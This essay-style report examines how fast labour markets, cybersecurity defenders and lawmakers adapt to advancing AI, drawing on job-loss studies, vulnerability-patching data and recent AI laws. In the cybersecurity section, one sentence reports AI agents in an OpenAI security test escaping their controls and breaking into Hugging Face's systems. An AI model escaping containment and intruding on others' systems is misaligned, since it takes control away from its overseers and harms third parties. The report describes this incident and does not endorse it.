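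Adoption could come late and then fast if firms are waiting for agents to become reliable enough. Suppose an agent saves the insurer $1 for every claim it settles correctly and costs it $5 for every mistake. At 80% accuracy, the agent would save $80 and lose $100 on every 100 claims, so the insurer would lose money by using it. At 90%, it would save $90 and lose $50, and every insurer with similar costs would want it at the same time. The clerks would have had little practice with agents and little warning before then.

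Agents might also do much of the work of installing themselves. A factory owner needed a new building, but a good enough agent could read the insurer's manuals, log in to its existing software, learn from old claims and help redesign the process. Competition would then push the remaining firms to follow. In Mint, the economist Raghuram Rajan complains that his bank still doesn't have a reliable chatbot, but says that may change because Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. If a few banks get much better chatbots this way, the others will have to keep up.

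Ode is also evidence that agents can't yet install themselves, because Anthropic wouldn't need to send engineers if they could. If the time its engineers spend on each customer drops from months to days, the slow stages in Narayanan's table are getting faster. Accountability would still hold some firms back, since a bank has to answer to its regulator for a wrong decision however quickly it installed the software. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* takes the sensible middle position that electricity arguably needed up to forty years to spread and AI will spread faster.

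### The missing beginners

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. That period ends in May 2030. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that he expects AI to differ from earlier technologies because it can replace human thinking more generally and may change the economy far faster. He called lasting job losses a "decent possibility".

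The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from firms that the payroll company ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then tracks employment in each group by age.

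They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so the exposed group is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15%. (Newspaper readers could easily take "19%" to mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs, which is wrong on both counts. The fall was 11%, and firms mostly achieved it by hiring fewer people.)

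The age pattern is the strongest reason to suspect that AI caused the job losses among young workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, when it should have fallen too if exposed industries were simply doing badly. The losses among the young are also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, and are absent where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. One plausible explanation for the age pattern is that AI can supply the textbook knowledge that makes up most of what a beginner offers, but not what people learn from years on the job.

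Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared, and could have hurt some industries more than others. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point to remote work. Many jobs exposed to AI are also jobs that people do from home, where a manager may find it harder to train a beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations, and education as well, by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding each factor constant:

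| Held constant | Shortfall for ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Work from home | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work about 15% of it. Education explains half, and what remains after accounting for it could be due to chance. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. Or AI may have weakened it, because the tasks AI does best are the ones graduates do, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The researchers' data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also found that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, especially in the pandemic, and that the gap is larger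 at ADP's firms than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, though the reduction could be small. It is far less than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. But the gap grew by four percentage points in a year, and these records end before the strongest models of autumn 2026 could have had much effect.

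### Programmers

If AI were about to replace office workers in general, programmers should be the first to lose their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, looked for mass layoffs clearly caused by AI and found none. When Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, its founder attributed the cuts to AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI is a reason. By late May, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000.

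Executives may be cutting jobs because of what they expect from AI, so workers could lose their jobs even if the AI doesn't work. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had done so because of AI they had already put in place.

Layoffs are a poor measure of lost jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say, because companies can also shrink by not hiring. If a company with 1,000 programmers loses a tenth of them every year and stops hiring, it will have 729 after three years without laying anyone off. Layoff figures don't include the 22-year-olds it would have hired. Narayanan and Kapoor report a better measure from economists at the Federal Reserve, who estimate that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but about 3 percentage points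 a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that means roughly 9% fewer engineers than there would have been. The method misses people who work for themselves, so the true loss may be smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software engineers to hold up. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and then checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work of writing code, but they think people will keep doing the other two parts even when AI gets much better, partly because companies and legislators can require it. But at the firm that He and colleagues studied, people had stopped reviewing about a third of the changes by April 2026, so they were already doing less checking than this account suggests. It is also uncertain how much of the work is coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which it took up anywhere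 from 9% to 61% of developers' time. At 9%, perfect AI would hardly raise productivity, but at 61% it could make each developer about 2.6 times as productive.

Whether higher productivity leads to fewer jobs depends on how much more software people want. If AI halves the engineering time that a program needs, employment falls unless buyers want at least twice as many programs. In the past, demand grew fast enough to add jobs. American programming jobs rose from almost none in 1950 to millions, even as each programmer became far more productive. But Demirer and colleagues found that the recent surge in new apps did not increase total app use. The extra demand may be for software that companies write for their own staff, which nobody measures well.

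### How workers coped with earlier shocks

Past shocks suggest that people who lose a whole line of work take a very long time to recover, and many never do. The best-studied recent case is the "China shock", the surge in Chinese imports after 1990. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas of the United States where factories competed with Chinese goods to areas where they didn't. American factories might have been failing for other reasons, so they estimated each area's exposure from China's exports to other rich countries. In *The China Shock* (2016), they reported that wages stayed low and unemployment stayed high in the exposed areas for at least a decade.

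Their later paper with two colleagues, *Places versus People* (2025), followed individual workers up to 2019. By then, employment in the exposed areas had more than recovered, but the new jobs, in services such as health care and retail, had gone mainly to young adults and immigrants. Few former factory workers had taken them, and people in these areas had become less likely to move away. Employment in a town can therefore recover while most of the people who lost their jobs are no better off.

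Retraining has helped less than politicians tend to hope. The US Department of Labor tested its main training programme in a randomised trial in 28 areas, starting in 2011. In the first two and a half years, people with access to paid training earned no more than people who only got personal help from a job counsellor, though the counselling itself raised earnings. Training takes people out of work for a while, so a longer study might have found more benefit.

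Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studied people who had lost their jobs to imports and applied for a package of retraining and income support. Applications went to officials almost at random, and some officials approved more than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers with and without help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of the decade they no longer earned more per year than those who didn't.

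The most successful programmes screen applicants and train those they accept for specific jobs that local employers are struggling to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, found that such programmes raised earnings by roughly an eighth to a third. Screening probably accounts for part of the success, so a programme open to every laid-off clerk would probably do worse.

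AI's effect on workers differs from the China shock in several ways. Chinese imports hit towns that depended on one or two factories, whereas office workers exposed to AI tend to live in cities with many employers and to have more education, which usually makes it easier to change jobs. So far AI has also mostly affected people at the start of their careers. A 22-year-old can switch fields much more easily than a 50-year-old furniture maker, and AI itself may make the new field easier to learn.

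In other ways, AI could be harder to adjust to than Chinese import competition was. Economists attribute about two million lost American jobs to that competition between 1999 and 2011. Those jobs were a small part of the workforce, and factory workers could see which other jobs were safe from imports. If Amodei is right about how general AI is, it will affect many of the occupations that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Retraining also takes time, and if AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold during a two-year course. A claims clerk who starts a bookkeeping course today has to guess what AI will be able to do when she finishes, and so does whoever designed the course.

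## Cybersecurity: finding flaws faster than they are fixed

Once a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers know that any machine without the fix is vulnerable. The technicians who look after a hospital's network may therefore have a few days to install it, compared with the year or two a claims clerk has to retrain. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

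Being good at writing code includes being good at finding mistakes in it. Cybersecurity is therefore the clearest current test of whether defenders adjust too slowly (premise 5) and whether the harm done in the meantime is serious and doesn't correct itself (premise 6).

### Why the last step is slow

Someone first has to discover a flaw. If she is honest, she reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a fix, test it and publish it as an update. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the update. AI can speed up every step before the last, which depends on thousands of organisations that may never have heard of the flaw.

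Suppose the flaw is in a hospital scanner's software. The hospital usually can't change that software, so it waits for the manufacturer to confirm that the scanner still works safely with the update. Then it has to take the scanner out of use for a morning and reschedule the patients booked for it. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the model, no update will come, and the hospital has to buy a new scanner or disconnect the old one from the network. Power and water companies have the same problem with control equipment that runs for decades. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, on the NCSC's November 2026 annual report, mentions energy systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet.

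Delays in installing security fixes have harmed hospitals before. Microsoft had published a fix two months before a malicious program called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017, leading them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

Verizon, an American telecoms company, measures how long organisations take to repair known flaws in its yearly study of data breaches. The 2024 edition found that, once repairs were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those already used in attacks. About 8% were still open after a year. Mass attacks on such flaws typically became visible within five days. The 2025 edition found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, which are the most exposed, during the year.

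These figures predate the strongest models, but the habits behind them persist. BACS, the Swiss national cyber security office, reported that in late 2025 criminals were still getting into organisations through a 2024 flaw in SonicWall network devices, because some owners had not fully followed the maker's instructions. BACS now advises installing critical updates within 24 hours on any system reachable from the internet.

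### What AI can do to a test network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, much as METR does for programming, but its main estimates use an 80% reliability threshold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. At those rates, time horizons would multiply by 2.8 and by almost six in a year, respectively. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

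It is not yet clear whether those two models began a faster trend, partly because AISI's tasks have become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. For most tasks, AISI also relies on experts' estimates of how long a person would need. The trend up to February is more reliable, since leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

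AISI also builds practice networks. In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take over a simulated company, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

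Both networks are easier to attack than a well-run hospital's, because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. But once an attacker had got in, the network of a small clinic whose only technician works one day a week might not be much harder.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and limited access to its full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, this level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. That is a far stronger claim than success on an undefended practice network, but OpenAI assigned the rating itself.

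### The adaptation buffer

Dangerous abilities appear first in a few expensive models whose owners can refuse customers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Later, the same abilities appear in *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave the name *adaptation buffer* to the period when society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. She was replying to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's laboratory. The paper proposed keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands permanently by tracking chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards.

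Toner accepts the danger but thinks permanent restriction would fail. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any *fixed* level of ability falls quickly. An ability that once needed a world-class computing centre may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even real nuclear non-proliferation, which can rely on a physical bottleneck, has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

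Toner would therefore delay the spread of each ability for a while and use the time to prepare. Better forecasts of what is coming would add to that time by letting preparation start earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that adaptation should complement controls on the models themselves, and Toner adds a deadline for adapting.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the buffer for cybersecurity. The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but by only 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the practice networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. A long run on a practice network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

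For the next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, the lag depends heavily on what is measured. The British and American institutes tested it together in July for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to finish it. It averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, a model five months older. But in a test of 41 real flaws in a web browser's code, it never achieved the most serious result, complete control over what the program does. The leading American models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average.

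### Fitting the repairs into the buffer

If a frontier model finds a flaw on the day the model is released, and an open-weight model can find the same flaw four months later, defenders have about 120 days to report the flaw, repair it and install the repair. With a lag of seven months, they have about 210 days. The software's maintainers need part of that time to prepare the repair, and researchers who report flaws often give them 90 days before publishing the details.

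Verizon's two points, half of the flaws still open after 55 days and 8% after a year, allow a rough estimate of how many would remain when the buffer ends:

| Lag of open-weight models | Still open if the repair takes 90 days to write | Still open if it takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | more than half | about 37% |
| 7 months | about 34% | about 22% |

So even if AI helped maintainers write every repair in two weeks, a fifth or more of the flaws would still be open when attackers could find them on their own. The share may well be higher, because Verizon counted flaws that criminals were already using, which companies treat as urgent. A flaw that only a friendly AI has found seems less urgent. But attackers can't always use an open flaw. The hospital that can't update its scanner can separate the scanner from the network that carries email, which also protects against flaws nobody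 has found yet.

A short lag between frontier and open-weight models still gives defenders better tools. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that frontier models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. A defender with the newest model can therefore search more thoroughly than a criminal limited to open-weight ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but only as part of a broader defence. Even if a better model finds more flaws, a hospital still has to take its scanner out of use for a morning to fix them.

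### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

To give defenders more time, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a limited group of defensive partners under Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Epoch AI puts the initiative at over $100 million and says its stated purpose is to secure "the world's most critical software". In June, Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI was now a tool of national strategic consequence.

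Starting with widely used software makes sense, because one repair to a common operating system can protect millions of machines. But finding flaws is only useful if someone fixes them. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports official advice that organisations need staff and procedures to weed out false alarms, decide what is urgent and make the repairs. Suppose three volunteers maintain a small program that half the internet relies on, and together they can check and repair ten reports a week. If an AI sends them 1,000 reports, they will be busy for almost two years. They would be better off with 50 reports that someone has already checked, each with a suggested repair. Security improves only when repairs are running on the machines that need them, so the number of flaws an AI finds is a poor measure of progress.

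One company's restraint also can't preserve the buffer for long. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests that same spring. According to Epoch AI, sceptics noted that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. The lack of a catastrophe is fair evidence that a model this capable doesn't bring immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that the ability is harmless, because OpenAI controls who uses GPT-5.5 and criminals need time to learn a new tool.

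### The attacks of autumn 2026

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test with reduced safeguards escaped its controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the autumn, criminals were using agents too. In November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had disabled services or breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers had combined software built for testing one's own defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. One security firm counted 10,848 services running such software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

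On 24 November, Switzerland published its first confirmed cases of attackers using AI agents. The Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) stated that the agents had helped compromise companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and that every such attack the centre knew of had succeeded. Two days later the count was five attacks, four of them successful. Three had targeted critical infrastructure, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF said included electricity, water and telecommunications providers, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*.

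The reported success rate overstates how often these attacks succeed. An organisation that fends one off may never notice it or learn that an AI was involved, so the authorities will mostly hear about the successful ones. The number of cases is also small. Operators of Swiss critical infrastructure had filed 200 compulsory reports of cyberattacks in the first half of 2026, or about eight a week. The intrusions did not seriously disrupt critical services, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which cites an interview with the centre's director. So far, this is weak evidence for premise 6, though an intruder who has broken into a water company can do damage later.

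These attacks also differ from those that Mythos Preview made people fear. The British agency found attackers getting in through default passwords, wrongly configured systems and similar neglect, rather than through new flaws or known ones that owners had failed to patch, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The Swiss cases did include known software flaws along with weak passwords, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* reports. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one with Mythos Preview's abilities would have been due between early August and early November, just when the attacks increased. AISI had warned, however, that the lag before April might not hold for so large a jump.

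Installing updates faster would therefore have stopped only some of these intrusions. Many of the victims had been protected because attacking them wasn't worth a criminal's time. An expert could always have found a small firm's forgotten server, but an agent can check thousands of servers cheaply. This counts against premise 5's critics, because owners had years, not months, to change a default password, and a longer buffer would not by itself have helped them. The situation is also mildly encouraging, because the necessary repairs are cheap and everyone already knows how to make them.

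Attackers may also need less expertise. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. How well users coordinate their tools matters more.

### Who gains in the long run

Many defenders expect AI to eventually help them more than it helps attackers, because software makers can use it to find flaws before release. If a company fixes a flaw before release, no one has to disclose it, and users such as hospitals don't have to install a patch.

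A simple model shows when finding and repairing flaws before release protects a program. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and one search by an AI finds each of them with probability *q*. The maker searches once before release and repairs the flaws it finds. An attacker then searches with an equally good AI and finds, on average, 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*) flaws. In an old program that nobody has repaired, the attacker finds 100 × *q*.

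| Share of flaws that one search finds | Flaws the attacker finds in new software | Flaws the attacker finds in old, unrepaired software |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

As AI improves, new software first becomes more dangerous and then much safer, while old software only becomes more dangerous. The maker can reduce the danger by searching for flaws more than once. If a program starts with 100 flaws and each search finds half of those remaining, four searches leave about six, of which the attacker finds three. But an attacker may need only one, and companies keep adding new code, some of which no person has reviewed.

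Coding agents could also reduce the amount of old software. Claude's 11-day translation of Bun into Rust is an early example. If agents can do the same for the programs that run power stations, the right-hand column of the table will matter less each year. Someone would still have to test the new version on a working power station, because a translation can introduce new faults, as Bun's did.

People who worry about the transition can accept all of this, because their concern is that the old software is in use now and the defences are arriving slowly. The NCSC expects AI to eventually become the best defence against AI agents, but recommends getting the basics right until then. In July 2026 the British government announced a "Cyber Shield" that would use frontier AI to protect the whole country, as Futurescot reported. It may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at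 security*. If open-weight models trail the frontier by seven months, they would gain an ability that appears at the frontier today more than four years before the shield was finished. New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, which makes a hospital's rehearsed plan for running a ward on paper as important as any software update.

Toner also doubts that society would cope if several new kinds of misuse, economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis all came within the same few years. She says that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may prove too hard.

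Defenders can move quickly when a few organisations can act for everyone else. Fraudsters abroad used to call people in Switzerland from false Swiss numbers, pretending to be the authorities. After Switzerland extended its caller-identification rules to such calls, reports of this fraud fell by more than 75% in July 2026. A few telephone companies had to change their systems, and millions of people were better protected without installing anything.

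## How long laws and public institutions take

Switzerland reduced calls from false numbers by extending rules it already had, but governments that want to regulate frontier AI mostly have to write new ones, which often takes years. Law changes more slowly than the technology it governs, a gap legal scholars call the *pacing problem*. This is Ogburn's cultural lag applied to legislation, and it suggests that lawmakers should start early.

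The *Collingridge dilemma* gives governments a reason to wait. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A law based on that view would have addressed the dust but not the exhaust fumes.

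How long legislators should wait before writing a rule depends on how fast the harm arrives. Suppose a rule written today has a 30% chance of working, because legislators have to guess what will go wrong, while a rule written in two years has an 80% chance. If the harm would be spread evenly over ten years, acting now prevents 30% of it on average, and waiting prevents 64% (80% of the last eight years' harm). If AI causes the same harm over three years, acting now still prevents 30%, but waiting prevents 27%. Legislators do best if they write a rule now and replace it in two years, which prevents 70% in the slow case and 47% in the fast one. But amendments can also lag behind the technology (the pacing problem), so legislators may not replace the rule in time.

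### Amodei's Treebeard

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the fullest account of the pacing problem by the head of an AI laboratory. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day just to greet another tree. Two hobbits try to persuade him to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, Amodei writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". He grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, because they have grave powers.

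Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for laws that would make companies publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain why. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but he didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law could have missed it. He had seen this problem with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where people following a fixed list of requirements can easily spend 95% of their effort on things that turn out to matter very little. Amending a law is much harder than rewriting a company's own rules. Transparency laws would at least produce evidence for a better law later.

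He thinks this evidence now exists, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview. He therefore wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. He says stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear material, may become necessary, but that it is too early to write them.

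Anthropic's draft law tries to deal with both problems. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review these thresholds at least once a year. A companion plan for job losses would add measures as unemployment rises, such as wage insurance at around 5% and broader unemployment benefits at around 10%. Legislators could agree on such a plan before they agree on whether AI will destroy many jobs. However, unemployment figures would not have shown the shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25, because overall employment was still growing.

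Amodei also wants to change some regulations that could slow the use of AI. He says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he fears that a surge of drugs designed with AI would overwhelm it. Among other things, he proposes deciding now what evidence would let a computer simulation replace an animal test, so that drug makers don't have to keep running tests that are no longer needed.

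### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine that everything invented or discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, would have started in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

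If everything had sped up tenfold, including people, history would have taken the same course in less time. Problems arise when only some things speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In a small example they give from the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

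The thought experiment illustrates why fast change would be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that such change is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for that separately, from growth in the amount of thinking that AI can do. They also accept that AI advisers might help officials decide faster and better, although people would still have to read the advice and agree on it. Their strongest examples are irreversible decisions, such as firing a missile. Most AI laws can be revised. A legislature that sets the wrong reporting deadline, for example, can change it the next year.

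### How long recent rules took

| Measure | First step | Duties begin | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main high-risk duties | April 2021 (proposal) | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 (bill) | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 (bill) | January 2026 | 1 year |
| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 (signing) | December 2026 to January 2027 | 3 to 4 months |

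The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI, which includes programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. The EU then moved most of them to December 2027, largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. If AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can handle, doubles every four months, it would grow 16-fold during that 16-month delay. At the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about fivefold.

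Those factors overstate the harm from the delay. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants does the same harm no matter how long a task AI can complete, and applicants will lack the new protection for 16 months at either rate. A law passed faster might even have been worse. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Parliament and the member governments added such rules during the negotiations, and the rules have applied since August 2025. If the EU had finished in a year, it would have had to amend the law almost immediately.

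American states have been quicker. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which starts in January 2027, will give them 72 hours to report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts the same month and adds independent audits from 2028.

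None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so they provide the transparency that Amodei wanted before 2026 but not the testing he wants now. New York's fines are also small. The maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is about 24 minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its reported July rate of $65 billion a year.

The White House accord took the least time because it needed no law. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed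 to set up the team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Nobody can fine a company that misses these dates. President Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023, so the accord doesn't show that the government has become faster at making binding rules.

### Washington since October

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models or report serious incidents. Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) that a June executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before release, but compliance was voluntary.

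The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act. In June its House sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced the bill in July. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". On 19 November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without her Republican partner.

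Congress has moved faster on the resources AI needs. On 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan law that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity they use or to build their own supply (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). This appears to be the bill senators introduced in September (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If so, it became law in about three months. Three bills to restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to China are also close to passing.

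### If Congress could legislate in an afternoon

Congressional procedure delays bills. A bill goes through committees in both chambers, and if it hasn't passed when a Congress ends in January, it has to start again. Committees also compete for jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues note that the likely next Speaker had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The three chip bills have been waiting to be added to the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

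Legislators would still need to know what to put in a law. Much of the information they need belongs to the companies, and even METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence. The federal government has only now started to consider whether laboratories should have to report hacking and security breaches to it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, that question is in the charter of a task force that Trump created in October. The task force's report is due after 120 days, around the start of February. Europe's missing standards were a similar problem, because a legislature can require AI to be accurate and secure long before engineers agree on how to measure either.

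Lobbyists would have less time, but so would their opponents. In 2025 Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, led a campaign to remove an earlier measure on chip exports from the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The White House supported the campaign, so it is hard to tell how much the money achieved. Lobbying doesn't always work. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that a trade group for technology companies asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law this year, but he signed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

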